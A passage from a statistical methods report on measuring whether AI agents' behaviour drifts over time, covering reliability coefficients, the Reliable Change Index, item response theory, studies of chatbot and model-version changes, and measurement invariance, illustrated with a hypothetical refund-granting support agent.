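Here σ²_b is the variance between the items being compared and σ²_w is the variance within each item across repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times on each question and calculated the ICC with questions as the items. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose tasks require tools and several steps, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires finding and combining documents. They call values below 0.50 poor and values of 0.75 or more good. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 repeats on structured tasks but took at least 32 on complex reasoning.

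However, a higher ICC does not always mean steadier answers. On the hardest GAIA tasks, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time with an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time with an ICC of 0.629. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the higher ICC as a gain in consistency, but GPT-5's results varied more from run to run than GPT-4o's, which were nearly always wrong. The total variance of right-or-wrong scores is about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of right answers. Multiplying this by 1 − ICC gives the variance within questions, which is about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ICC was still higher because its variance between questions was larger by an even greater factor.

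By contrast, when an agent gets nearly everything right, there is almost no variance between questions, so a little noise can produce a very low ICC. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the average standard deviation within each case, in the original score's units. For the support agent, that figure would be more useful than an ICC for judging whether a particular change stands out.

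Setting the temperature to zero also makes scores more reliable, but Lin warns that the most repeatable setting may be the least representative of ordinary use. Suppose that in normal operation the agent would grant a refund for one complaint 5% of the time at release and 45% of the time three months later. At temperature zero it could refuse both times, because refusal is still the more likely answer, and the test would show no change. If the probability instead rose from 45% to 55%, the same test could show a switch from never granting the refund to always granting it. Tests for drift should therefore use the deployed agent's temperature, tools and instructions, and deal with the noise by repeating the test.

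### A variance breakdown

An ICC based on questions shows how far questions differ in difficulty. To compare agents, or one agent at different times, we need to know how much each source contributes to the agent's overall score. Suppose that several shops have support agents with different notes, and that a judge rates the generosity of every reply from 0 to 100. With learning switched off, each agent answers the same 200 complaints several times a day on several days. These invented figures show what the analysis might find:

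| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 16 | Some agents are more generous on average |
| Item | 400 | Some complaints receive more generous replies from every agent |
| Occasion | 4 | An agent's whole score shifts from one day to another |
| Repeat | 300 | Replies to the same complaint differ between runs on one day |

The item variance is the largest, but it does not add to the error here because every agent answers the same complaints. Averaging over the 200 replies reduces the repeat variance to 300/200 = 1.5. The occasion variance stays at 4 because the day's shift affects all 200 replies alike. The error variance of a score from one run is therefore 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The reliability is 16/(16 + 5.5) = 0.74.

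Five runs on the same day would cut the repeat part to 0.3 but leave the occasion part at 4, so reliability would reach only 0.79. One run on each of three days would bring reliability to 0.90 with 600 replies instead of 1,000.

An evaluator who did all the repeats in one afternoon would not notice the occasion variance. Both runs would share that day's shift, so it would look like a real difference between agents, and the apparent reliability would be (16 + 4)/21.5 = 0.93.

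This kind of analysis is called generalizability theory. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying it to language models, explains that agreement between runs of one prompt on one model supports conclusions only about that prompt and model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows that using more items, wordings and repeats reduces the noise from each of these sources, but not the effect of a fixed choice such as the temperature or the scoring method. A full analysis also includes combinations of factors, such as an agent being unusually generous only about late parcels.

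### Five chatbots over thirty days

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, by the independent researcher Oleg Vasilyev, provides the most detailed recent measurements of day-to-day variation. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev tested five chatbot configurations twice a day: Mistral, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. In each test, the chatbot scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, and those of 15 hypothetical reforms on a scale from 1 to 5, for a total of 16,500 judgments across all tests.

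Every run took place in a new temporary chat, so the chatbots could not learn from earlier tests. The study therefore measures how much deployed chatbots vary because of chance, question order, news they may find online and changes by their suppliers, but not how an agent changes through its own experience.

The distances below are average absolute differences between two scores for the same presidential action.

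| Comparison | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day: Claude and Gemini | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Same chatbot, same day: Mistral | 0.55 |
| Extra difference between consecutive days | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Further growth from 1 to 25 days apart, without Mistral | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| The two Opus settings, same day | 0.38 |

The jump between consecutive days probably comes from the order of the items, which was randomised each day and kept the same for both of that day's runs. One more day of news could hardly change opinions about policies that were months or years old, and the jump appeared in all five configurations. Vasilyev acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the new order from that of the passing day. A third daily run in a different order would have separated them.

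After that first jump, the differences grew slowly. For Gemini, Sonnet and the two Opus settings, scores 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, still less than the typical gap between chatbots from two suppliers on the same day. On the reforms, the differences grew less or not at all.

Vasilyev also found three changes in the services. Sonnet 5 normally gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, but on six days it gave August. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less contested, although its scores for presidential actions hardly changed. This suggests that the provider was running a different model or configuration under the same name.

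The Mistral change coincided with a new interface on 27 September. The average comment on presidential actions grew from 31 to 90 characters, and average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. The difference between Mistral's two daily runs also fell, from 0.66 to 0.46, so a noise floor measured in early September would have been too high for October. Evaluators therefore need to measure the noise floor again after any known change to the system.

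Opus 5 gave unusually neutral answers on five days shortly before its successor's release. At the higher effort setting, 14% of its scores for presidential actions were zero on those days, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. The cause is unknown. Vasilyev had chosen the five days by looking at the results, which makes a difference easy to find. He therefore also compared all days before the release with all days after it, and eleven of the twelve measures still differed significantly.

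### Why unsigned distances always show drift

Two consecutive runs of the same chatbot differed by at least 0.27 points, though the chatbot had presumably not drifted in between. Vasilyev's measure ignores the sign of each difference, so a rise of one point and a fall of one point average to one instead of zero. Any measure of this kind gives a value above zero for an unchanged agent.

The size of this bias is easy to calculate if the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. Let each score have an error with standard deviation *s*. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √2 · *s*, and the average absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Multiplying the two gives 2*s*/√π, or about 1.13*s*. If the support agent's score has an error of 2 points, two tests of the same unchanged state will differ by about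 2.3 points on average. (The rule in Arike and colleagues' study of goal drift, which sets negative differences to zero, has half this bias.)

If the evaluator takes the absolute difference for each item and then averages, adding items makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce its bias. Adding repeats reduces the bias because it lowers *s*. Averaging four independent repeats of each item on each occasion halves the bias.

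The usual correction is to measure the same distance between repeats of an unchanged state and compare the two. Subtracting this baseline gives zero on average when nothing has changed, but understates real changes. With an error *s* of 2 points and a true change of 2 points, the average distance is about 2.8, and subtracting the baseline of 2.3 leaves only 0.5. Squared differences work better, because their average is the squared true change plus 2*s*². In this example, the average is 4 + 8 = 12 and the baseline is 8, so subtracting leaves 4, whose square root is the true change of 2 points. If the direction of change matters, as it does for a refund rate, it is simplest to keep the sign of the difference.

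Evaluators can shuffle the data to test whether a distance exceeds the baseline by more than chance would explain. Chauvin and colleagues do this with their own unsigned distance. They pool the responses from two dates, then repeatedly divide them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance. If only 1% of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

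The baseline must contain the same kinds of noise as the comparison. Vasilyev's same-day runs shared an item order, so they understate how much scores vary between days. The distance between consecutive days is a fairer baseline. Shuffling individual answers between two dates will likewise make an ordinary daily shift look like drift. The shop should instead test the saved release state and the current state on several days each, and shuffle whole days between the two groups.

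## How large must a change between two tests be to count as real?

Once the shop has measured its test's noise floor, it needs a rule for deciding when a difference between two scores is too large to be noise. Clinical psychologists use one called the Reliable Change Index to judge whether a single patient has changed during therapy.

### Judging one patient

*Clinical Significance* (Jacobson and Truax, 1991) criticises psychotherapy trials for reporting only group averages. An average can improve while some patients get worse, and a statistically impressive improvement can still be trivial. In the paper's example, an obesity treatment reduces average weight by two pounds. If almost everyone loses about two pounds, the usual measure of effect size will be large, but few patients would be satisfied.

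The index compares one patient's change with the change that measurement error alone would produce. It takes four steps.

1. Calculate the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between a patient's observed score and true score: SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*). Here SD is the standard deviation of scores in a comparison group and *r* is the test's reliability.
2. Calculate the standard error of the difference: S_diff = √(2 × SEM²). It is larger than the SEM because both scores contain error.
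3. Divide the change by this figure: index = (second score − first score) / S_diff.
4. Call the change reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If errors follow a normal distribution, only 5% of unchanged patients will get a result this extreme.

Jacobson and Truax give the example of a patient whose score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a test with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. The standard error of measurement is 3.35, and the standard error of the difference between two scores is 4.74. The reliable change index is 15/4.74 = 3.16, which is above the cutoff of 1.96, so the change is reliable. On this test, any change of more than 9.3 points would be reliable.

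An index between −1.96 and 1.96 does not show that the patient stayed the same. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, calls such results "indeterminate" and notes that some researchers, including neuropsychologists, prefer a threshold of 1.645 because they find 1.96 too strict. With 1.645, one unchanged patient in ten will appear to have changed.

### The same calculation for an agent

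In the previous section's invented generosity ratings, the true differences between agents had a variance of 16 and the error of a single run had a variance of 5.5, so the scores had an SD of √21.5 = 4.64 and a reliability of 0.744. In this example, one agent scores 40 at release and 46 three months later. The table shows the calculation for a single run on each occasion, and for an average of three runs on three different days.

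| | One run per occasion | Three days per occasion |
|---|---|---|
| SEM | 2.35 | 1.35 |
| S_diff | 3.32 | 1.91 |
| Index for a 6-point rise | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Smallest reliable change | 6.5 points | 3.8 points |

The same six points are indeterminate in the first design and reliable in the second.

The SEM in the first column is the square root of the error variance, 5.5. Psychologists usually have to calculate it from a group's SD and reliability because they cannot test a patient dozens of times in the same state. A supplement (2023) to a critique of the index illustrates the difference with a child, Mac, who measures 98 cm one month and 99 cm the next. Measuring eight classmates twice gives a threshold of 1.39 cm, so Mac's 1 cm of growth does not count as reliable. Measuring Mac five times on each occasion would lower the threshold for a change in his average height to about 0.7 cm.

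Evaluators can do the same with copies of an agent, which makes the index easier to apply to agents than to people. If they instead use the formula with standard deviation and reliability, both figures must come from the same set of scores.

### Reliable changes and important ones

Jacobson and Truax treat reliable change as only half of what a patient hopes for. The other half is to end up in the range of people without the problem. In their example, patients average 40 points before therapy and healthy people average 60, both with an SD of 7.5. They propose three possible cutoffs for recovery:

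- 55, two standard deviations above the patients' average
- 45, two standard deviations below the healthy average
- 50, halfway between the two averages

They prefer the halfway point when the two groups overlap and good data exist for both. The patient who reached 47.5 has therefore changed reliably but not recovered.

Jacobson and Truax also applied both tests to 30 couples in marital therapy. On one questionnaire, 33% recovered, 30% improved reliably without recovering, and 37% did neither. The cutoff is also subject to measurement error, and when they allowed for that, 14 of the 30 couples were too close to the cutoff to classify.

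For the support agent, the shop has to choose the cutoff itself. Suppose a generosity score above 50 would put refunds over budget. The rise from 40 to 46, measured over three days, is reliable but harmless. A rise from 49 to 51 would cross the limit, but the shop could not yet be sure that the agent had changed at all. With enough testing, even a half-point rise would be reliable, but it would still not matter.

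Medical researchers often choose a cutoff by comparing the score with a measure that is easier to interpret. Lee, Peipert and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying meaningful change on PROMIS short forms in cancer patients*, recommend first testing for reliable change, then relating it to changes in patients' answers on a separate measure with distinct categories. The shop could ask staff to review a sample of replies, then find the generosity score at which staff start overturning the agent's decisions.

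### Real changes that the index misses

The 1.96 threshold limits false alarms but misses many real changes. McAleavey (2021), in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, argues that the index is the best method in only a few situations, largely because it is insensitive to real change. According to the supplement, a true change equal to S_diff has a 17% chance of passing the threshold. In the one-run design above, the shop would miss a true rise of 3.3 points about five times out of six, and a true rise of 6.5 points, the size of the threshold, half the time.

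Changes that pass the threshold will look too large. A true rise of 3.3 points can measure above 6.5 only if random error adds to it, and according to the supplement, such changes appear about 2.5 times their true size on average. The shop would see a rise of around 8 points, and the next test would probably show most of it gone. The shop might then credit something it did between the tests, such as editing the agent's notes, for a recovery that never happened. A fresh set of runs on the saved state would give a fairer estimate of the change.

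McAleavey suggests other methods for cases where a missed change is as serious as a false alarm, as is common in safety testing. An operator who only has to read a few replies after a false alarm should accept more false alarms to miss fewer changes.

### Which error belongs in the formula

The original formula uses one SEM for both tests, so it assumes that scores are equally noisy each time. Maassen (2004), in *The standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index*, compares three ways of calculating the standard error and prefers a version that allows for different variances at the start and end:

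S_diff = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²)

This correction matters for agents, whose answers may become more or less variable as they learn. If the SEM is 2 points at release and 4 points later, S_diff is 4.5. Using the release SEM for both tests would give an S_diff of 2.8, which would cause too many false alarms.

In a reply, *Standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index*, Temkin (2004) argues that this "classical approach" leads to poor estimates. The alternative is to test a group of people twice, when they should not have changed in between, and use the standard deviation of the differences in their scores. Maassen objects that this counts variation in practice effects twice. It is also hard to be sure that nobody in the group has really changed. With agents, the runs that measure the noise floor guarantee that the agent has not changed, so the direct approach is a good option. It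 also captures sources of noise that nobody thought to include in a formula.

Psychologists also disagree about which measure of reliability to use. Jacobson and Truax recommended test-retest reliability, but many later researchers have used internal consistency. Internal consistency describes how well the items in a single test agree, and it needs only one round of testing. Blampied reports that the question is still unresolved. McAleavey accepts only test-retest reliability over short intervals.

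Internal consistency would be a poor measure of reliability for an agent because, like repeats done in one afternoon, it misses day-to-day shifts. In the invented figures, leaving out these shifts would cut the threshold from 6.5 points to 3.4. The six-point rise, measured with one run per occasion, would then count as reliable, although neither the agent nor the data had improved.

### Regression to the mean and practice effects

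People or agents chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average on the next test, even if they have not changed. This effect, called regression to the mean, happens because an extreme score usually contains some luck, which does not carry over.

Jacobson and Truax give a formula for the expected true score:

*T* = *r* × *X* + (1 − *r*) × *M*

Here *X* is the observed score and *M* is the group's average. Suppose the shops' agents average 40 and an evaluator investigates one because it scored 50, the highest score. With a reliability of 0.744, its estimated true score is 47.4. If the evaluator tries to correct the agent and tests it again, we would expect its score to fall by 2.6 points even if the correction did nothing. To account for this, the evaluator can use the estimated true score as the baseline, or test the chosen agent again before changing it and use the second result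 instead.

Practice effects are changes in score caused by having taken the test before. They are common in tests of memory and reasoning, so neuropsychologists often subtract the average gain of an untreated control group before dividing by S_diff, or use a regression to predict each person's second score from the first. Evaluators who test disposable copies of an agent need these adjustments less.

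Blampied concludes that none of the alternatives to the Jacobson-Truax method has won general support. Researchers often recommend the original because it is simple and tends to give results similar to those of more complicated methods.

### Versions based on item response theory

The standard formula gives everyone the same SEM, but a test is rarely equally precise for everyone. An arithmetic test for ten-year-olds can distinguish between two average pupils much better than between two mathematicians, who will both get full marks.

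Item response theory models this directly. In a common version, the probability of a "yes" on an item is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the person's latent trait, *b* is the level of the trait at which a yes becomes as likely as a no, and *a* is how sharply the item separates people above and below that level. Each item contributes *a*² × *P*(1 − *P*) units of information about θ, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. The index is then the change in θ divided by √(SE₁² + SE₂²), with a separate standard error for each score.

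Suppose the support agent answers 200 complaints, each with *a* = 1. If it has a 50% chance of granting each refund, the total information is 50 and the standard error of θ is 0.14. If the chance is 5%, the information falls to 9.5 and the standard error rises to 0.32. To measure changes in a strict agent precisely, the shop would need to add complaints that the agent sometimes accepts.

In studies of patients, the choice of method affects who counts as changed. Hays, Spritzer and Reise (2021), in *Using Item Response Theory to Identify Responders to Treatment*, found a group whose emotional distress had changed reliably by the classical method but not by item response theory. This group's scores had moved by 7 to 8 points on average, against 11 to 12 for people flagged by both methods, and using the same SEM for everyone understated the error in them. In the example in *Assessing individual-level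 change in dementia research* (2021), the newer methods flagged more people overall, because the test was more precise than average over part of its range.

Jabrayilov, Emons and Sijtsma (2016), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory in Individual Change*, found that item response theory, the more complex model, was superior for tests of at least 20 items, but that classical test theory was generally better at detecting change with shorter tests. Campbell, in *An IRT Model-Based Reliable Change Index With Empirical Priors*, extends an item response theory method that also uses the group's average when estimating each person's score.

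### Two model updates, question by question

Reports of change between model releases usually give one average for a whole task, as with the fall in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers in 2023. An average can hide changes in opposite directions within the task.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts the Reliable Change Index to individual questions. It compares two pairs of small open models, Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. These are separate releases, so the results reflect what developers changed between versions, not what an agent learned in use.

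Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. It answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which gave 80,000 answers across all the models. The question takes the place of the patient, and its score is the share of its ten answers that were right. Cacioli calculated one S_diff for each pair of models and flagged every question whose score changed by more than 1.96 times S_diff. This threshold was 0.167 for Llama and 0.107 for Qwen.

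Total accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6% for Llama and from 44.9% to 47.7% for Qwen. Many questions were uninformative because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Cacioli therefore reports results with and without them.

| Pair | Questions | Reliably better | Reliably worse | No reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | All 2,000 | 11.0% | 10.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama | 952 informative | 33.7% | 28.4% | 37.9% |
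| Qwen | All 2,000 | 15.3% | 12.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen | 652 informative | 46.9% | 39.0% | 14.1% |

Among the informative questions, Llama improved on 321 and got worse on 270, a net gain of 51. Qwen improved on 306 and got worse on 254, a net gain of 52. Each total rose only modestly because declines on some questions offset most of the improvements on others.

The changes also differed by subject. Llama 3.1 did better in economics, law and psychology but worse in physics. Qwen 3 did better in everything except law, so a law firm that chose it for its higher total would have got a model that was worse at legal questions. The questions that changed for Llama were almost unrelated to those that changed for Qwen (correlation 0.11).

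The two rows for Llama do not agree. The percentages for all 2,000 questions add up to 426 changed questions, but those for the informative questions add up to 591. Leaving out questions that did not change should not affect the count. The two rows probably use slightly different thresholds. Scores can move only in steps of 0.1, so a threshold just below 0.2 flags a change of two answers in ten, while one just above 0.2 requires a change of three.

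Regression to the mean also affects the results. Of the 454 informative questions that Llama 3 got right at most twice in ten attempts, 163 improved and none got worse. Of the 187 that it got right at least eight times, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes this pattern partly to regression to the mean, but the method also guarantees the zeros. If a question has to lose three right answers to count as worse, one that starts with two cannot qualify. Sorting the questions by five of the old model's answers and measuring change from the other five would remove the part of the pattern that comes from luck, but not this limit. The differences between subjects are harder to explain by regression to the mean, because Cacioli did not choose the subjects by their scores.

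### What single answers missed

Most benchmark runs take one answer per question, often at temperature zero. Cacioli compared this practice with the ten-repeat method on 1,997 questions for the Llama pair. The single answers changed between right and wrong on 329 questions, but 83 of these changes were not reliable according to the index. The index flagged 425 questions as reliably changed, and on 179 of them (42%) the single answer did not change between right and wrong. A large change in probability can leave the single answer the same, as with the support agent's refunds at temperature zero.

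The 83 false alarms are 25% of the 329 questions that were flagged using single answers, not 25% of unchanged questions as the abstract says. About 1,570 questions had no reliable change, so the false alarms make up roughly 5% of those. Both error rates also depend on treating the index's classifications as correct, which is doubtful for many questions near its threshold.

### The permutation check

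To test whether the changes could be due to chance, Cacioli swapped the "old" and "new" labels at random 1,000 times and recounted the improved and worsened questions each time. A result passed if it exceeded 95% of the shuffled counts.

| Pair | Improved | Limit | Worse | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 321 | 229 | 270 | 229 |
| Qwen | 306 | 299 | 254 | 299 |

Qwen's count of worsened questions failed, and Cacioli concludes that shuffling alone could have produced it.

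But this check appears to test whether gains outnumber losses, not whether the changes are larger than noise. Swapping the labels turns a gain into a loss of the same size, so it changes the direction of each flagged change but not the number of flagged questions. The limits are also what we would expect from tossing a coin for each flagged question. Qwen had 560 flagged questions, and 560 tosses give more than 299 heads about 5% of the time. If gains clearly outnumber losses, the losses must fail the check, so Qwen's failure is not evidence that its losses were noise.

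Llama's 270 losses passed the limit of 229 only because the counts don't match. That limit corresponds to 426 flagged questions, but the observed gains and losses total 591. For 591 questions the limit would be about 316, and Llama's losses would fail too.

A better check would be to shuffle the twenty individual answers to each question between the two versions. This would show how many flags to expect if both versions were equally good at every question.

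### Why one threshold does not fit every question

A larger problem with Cacioli's method is that it uses a single threshold for all questions. A model's score on a question it always gets wrong is the same every time, but its score on a question it gets right half the time varies a lot. With ten repeats and a true rate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.158 for one score and 0.224 for the difference between two. The threshold for such a question should therefore be 1.96 × 0.224 = 0.44, not 0.167.

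The table shows the appropriate threshold for several true rates, and how often the Llama threshold would flag a question that had not changed.

| True rate of right answers | Appropriate threshold | Unchanged questions flagged at 0.167 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.15 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 24% |
| 30% | 0.40 | 46% |
| 50% | 0.44 | 50% |

The figures are the same for rates equally far above 50%. At a true rate of 50%, the index flags an unchanged question about half the time, while a threshold of 0.44 would flag it 4% of the time. The pooled threshold works as intended only for questions the model almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right.

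Part of the error arises because Cacioli seems to have combined the reliability of all 2,000 questions with the SD of the 952 informative ones. The full set has a higher reliability because it includes many questions with extreme and perfectly repeatable scores. Taking both figures from the informative questions would give a threshold of about 0.30, which is closer to correct on average but still too low for questions with middling scores.

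Cacioli acknowledges that using a single S_diff is a simplification but calls it conservative, because separate thresholds for questions of different difficulty flagged even more changes. This argument is weak because the separate thresholds may be too low. Questions of similar difficulty have similar scores, so the SD within each group is small. If the analysis kept a high reliability from the whole set, the formula SD × √(1 − *r*) would give a small SEM even for questions of middling difficulty, whose answers are the noisiest. Calculating the SEM directly from the ten repeats shows that the thresholds for these questions should be higher than the single threshold.

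Despite this criticism, the results still show that both updates made the models better at some questions and worse at others. At least half of the 426 Llama questions flagged as changed moved by five or more answers in ten. If none of the 952 informative questions had really changed, chance would produce at most about 40 changes of that size. At least half of the 560 flagged Qwen questions moved by nine or more answers, which almost never happens by chance. However, we cannot say that exactly 34% of Llama's informative questions improved and 28% got worse.

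### Modelling the counts directly

The simplest fix is to model each score as a binomial count of successes out of ten. The calculation then allows for more noise on questions where the agent succeeds about half the time.

Suppose the support agent refunds the same complaint in 2 of 10 runs at release and 5 of 10 three months later. Cacioli's Llama threshold would flag the rise of 0.3. A Bayesian analysis instead starts with a range of possible refund rates and uses the data to narrow it. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, *k* refunds in *n* runs lead to a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1. Its central 95% range, called a credible interval, runs from 6% to 52% at release and from 23% to 77% later. *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, which proposes this kind of analysis for comparing language models, treats a gap as meaningful when the intervals do not overlap, and here they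 overlap a lot. The probability that the refund rate rose at all is about 91%, which is suggestive but not enough to conclude that the agent has changed.

The shop has 200 complaints, however, and some will show a rise like this by luck. Even a perfectly set 5% threshold would flag about ten of them if the agent had not changed. A hierarchical model deals with this by estimating all the changes together. One version describes complaint *i* as follows:

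- The number of refunds in *n* runs follows a binomial distribution with rate *p*ᵢ₁ at release and *p*ᵢ₂ later.
- The log-odds of a refund, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), change by μ + δᵢ between the two dates.
- The individual departures δᵢ follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ.

μ is the agent's average change, and τ measures how much the change differs between complaints. The model estimates both from all the answers. If most complaints hardly change, τ will be small, and the model will attribute an isolated rise from 2 to 5 refunds mostly to chance. If many complaints show large changes, τ will be large, and the same rise is more likely to be real. The shop can then see whether the agent has become more generous overall, more generous about some complaints and stricter about others, or both.

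Cacioli describes a hierarchical or beta-binomial model as the proper treatment and presents the index as a simpler approximation. In a beta-binomial model, the success rate varies from case to case according to a beta distribution, so results can vary more than they would with a single fixed rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has applied such models to AI test scores with its HiBayES framework. On tasks from the agent benchmark GAIA, where success rates clustered at the extremes, a beta-binomial model fitted the data better than a plain binomial one.

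## Does the test still measure the same thing after the agent has learned?

Evaluators can conclude from a reliable change in score that an agent has become more generous or less careful only if they assume that the test works the same way at both dates. That assumption failed in the best-known report of drift in a language model, which tested the model on prime numbers.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

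Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, they asked each model whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was becoming stupider, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

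All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had moved the opposite way. In most cases the models had not done the division. One March reply listed every possible factor of 19,997, then stated that none divided it without trying any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's default guess had changed and that there was no evidence it had lost ability.

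Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers. The figures of 84% and 51% come from this revised version and also appear in the journal version in the *Harvard Data Science Review* (2024).

| Test of GPT-4 | March | June | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes, told to think step by step | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 |
| 500 primes and 500 composites, told to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 |
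| Same 1,000 numbers, without that instruction | 59.6% | 51.0% | −8.6 |

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on the mixed set, and the June version did hardly better. Telling the model to think step by step raised accuracy by 24.4 points in March but by only 0.1 in June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that the June version ignored this instruction and replied only yes or no, and Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this. About three quarters of the 33-point fall therefore comes from a change in how the model followed an instruction.

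The remaining 8.6 points are about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But they may not reflect lost ability. The June version called almost every number composite, and a model that does this will score about 50% no matter how well it can distinguish primes from composites. To find out whether ability was lost, evaluators would have to examine more than the model's yes-or-no answers, for example by checking whether it gives "prime" a higher probability for primes than for composites.

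Narayanan and Kapoor's view that all the versions were "equally awful" also needs qualifying. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, its overall accuracy of 84.0% means that it recognised about 70% of the composites. It probably did much better on these composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's because most composites have a small factor such as 2, 3 or 5, and their test excluded those. So with the original prompt, the March version could do something that the June version no longer did. Narayanan and Kapoor's slides of October 2023 say that after the change users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability.

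The coding test in the same study had a similar flaw. It checked only whether the model's output would run exactly as written. The June version tended to add explanatory text around its code, which counted as a failure even if the code was correct.

OpenAI changed these models between releases, so this is not a case of an agent learning from use. But a learning agent could pick up any of the same habits. It might start answering no by default, skip a step it was told to take, or write answers in a form the scoring program cannot read.

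### What has to stay the same

Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = *y*, *g*) = F(X | ξ = *y*)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the latent trait, *g* for the respondent's group, and F for the probability distribution of the answers. In a study of drift, *g* is the date of the test. Once we know how generous the support agent is, knowing the date should not help us predict its answers any better.

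Most tests of invariance use a one-factor model, which describes the answer to item *i* as

X*ᵢ* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ*ξ + ε*ᵢ*

The intercept α*ᵢ* is the expected answer when the trait is zero. The loading λ*ᵢ* is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error ε*ᵢ* covers random variation and anything peculiar to that item.

Suppose a judge rates the support agent's generosity from 1 to 5 on five kinds of complaint: late parcels, missing parcels, wrong sizes, changes of mind and lost receipts. Every item has an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 0.5, and the agent's trait at release is zero, so its average rating is 3.0. Over three months the agent learns that the courier's tracking data are unreliable, and it starts giving customers the benefit of the doubt about late and missing parcels. The intercepts of those two items each rise by 0.4, while the other intercepts, the loadings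 and the agent's trait stay the same.

The average rating rises by (0.4 + 0.4)/5 = 0.16. If the shop assumes that the items work as before, it will divide 0.16 by the loading of 0.5 and conclude that the agent's general generosity has risen by 0.32 units, when it has not changed. More repeats would only make the shop more confident in this wrong conclusion.

The problem is visible here in the individual items. Two ratings rose by 0.4 and the other three did not change, whereas a real rise of 0.32 in the trait would have added 0.16 to all five. But if all five intercepts had risen by 0.16, no analysis of the ratings alone could have distinguished that from a real change in the trait. Invariance tests can detect only uneven shifts. This is why the test on 500 primes was so misleading. Yes was always the right answer, so a greater readiness to say yes improved the score on every item.

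### Four levels of invariance

Researchers distinguish four levels, each of which adds a requirement to the one above it.

| Level | What must be equal on every occasion | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric | Loadings as well | How the trait relates to other things, such as customer ratings |
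| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Average levels of the trait, and so change over time |
| Strict | Error variances as well | The spread and reliability of raw scores |

*Dynamic Latent Class Structural Equation Modeling* (Faleh, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure at the configural level. A questionnaire for psychotherapy patients asks about three sides of their relationship with the therapist: the tasks they work on, the goals they share and the personal bond. In early sessions, patients' answers distinguished between the three. In later sessions, most patients answered as if they had a single overall opinion. A rise in the "goals" score is hard to interpret, because by the end there is no separate opinion about goals to measure. The support agent would change in the same way if it began with different standards for parcels and receipts, and later decided everything by how angry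 the customer sounded. Faleh and colleagues advise fitting the factor model at separate occasions before trying anything more complicated.

If the structure stays the same but a loading changes, the effect on an agent's score depends on the agent's trait level. Suppose one item's loading doubles from 0.5 to 1.0. An agent with a trait of 1 goes from 3.5 to 4.0 on that item, and an agent with a trait of −1 goes from 2.5 to 2.0, although neither has become more or less generous.

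The support agent's parcel items broke scalar invariance, the level that matters most for drift. Strict invariance matters when evaluators work with raw scores and want to use one threshold for reliable change on both dates. They can instead use a separate error for each date, as Maassen's formula in the previous section allows.

### How researchers test for it

Researchers fit a series of models to the same answers. The first requires only the same structure on each occasion. The next also requires the loadings to be equal across occasions, then the intercepts, then the error variances. These models are nested, so each is a special case of the one before. A stricter model cannot fit the data better, so researchers look at how much worse it fits.

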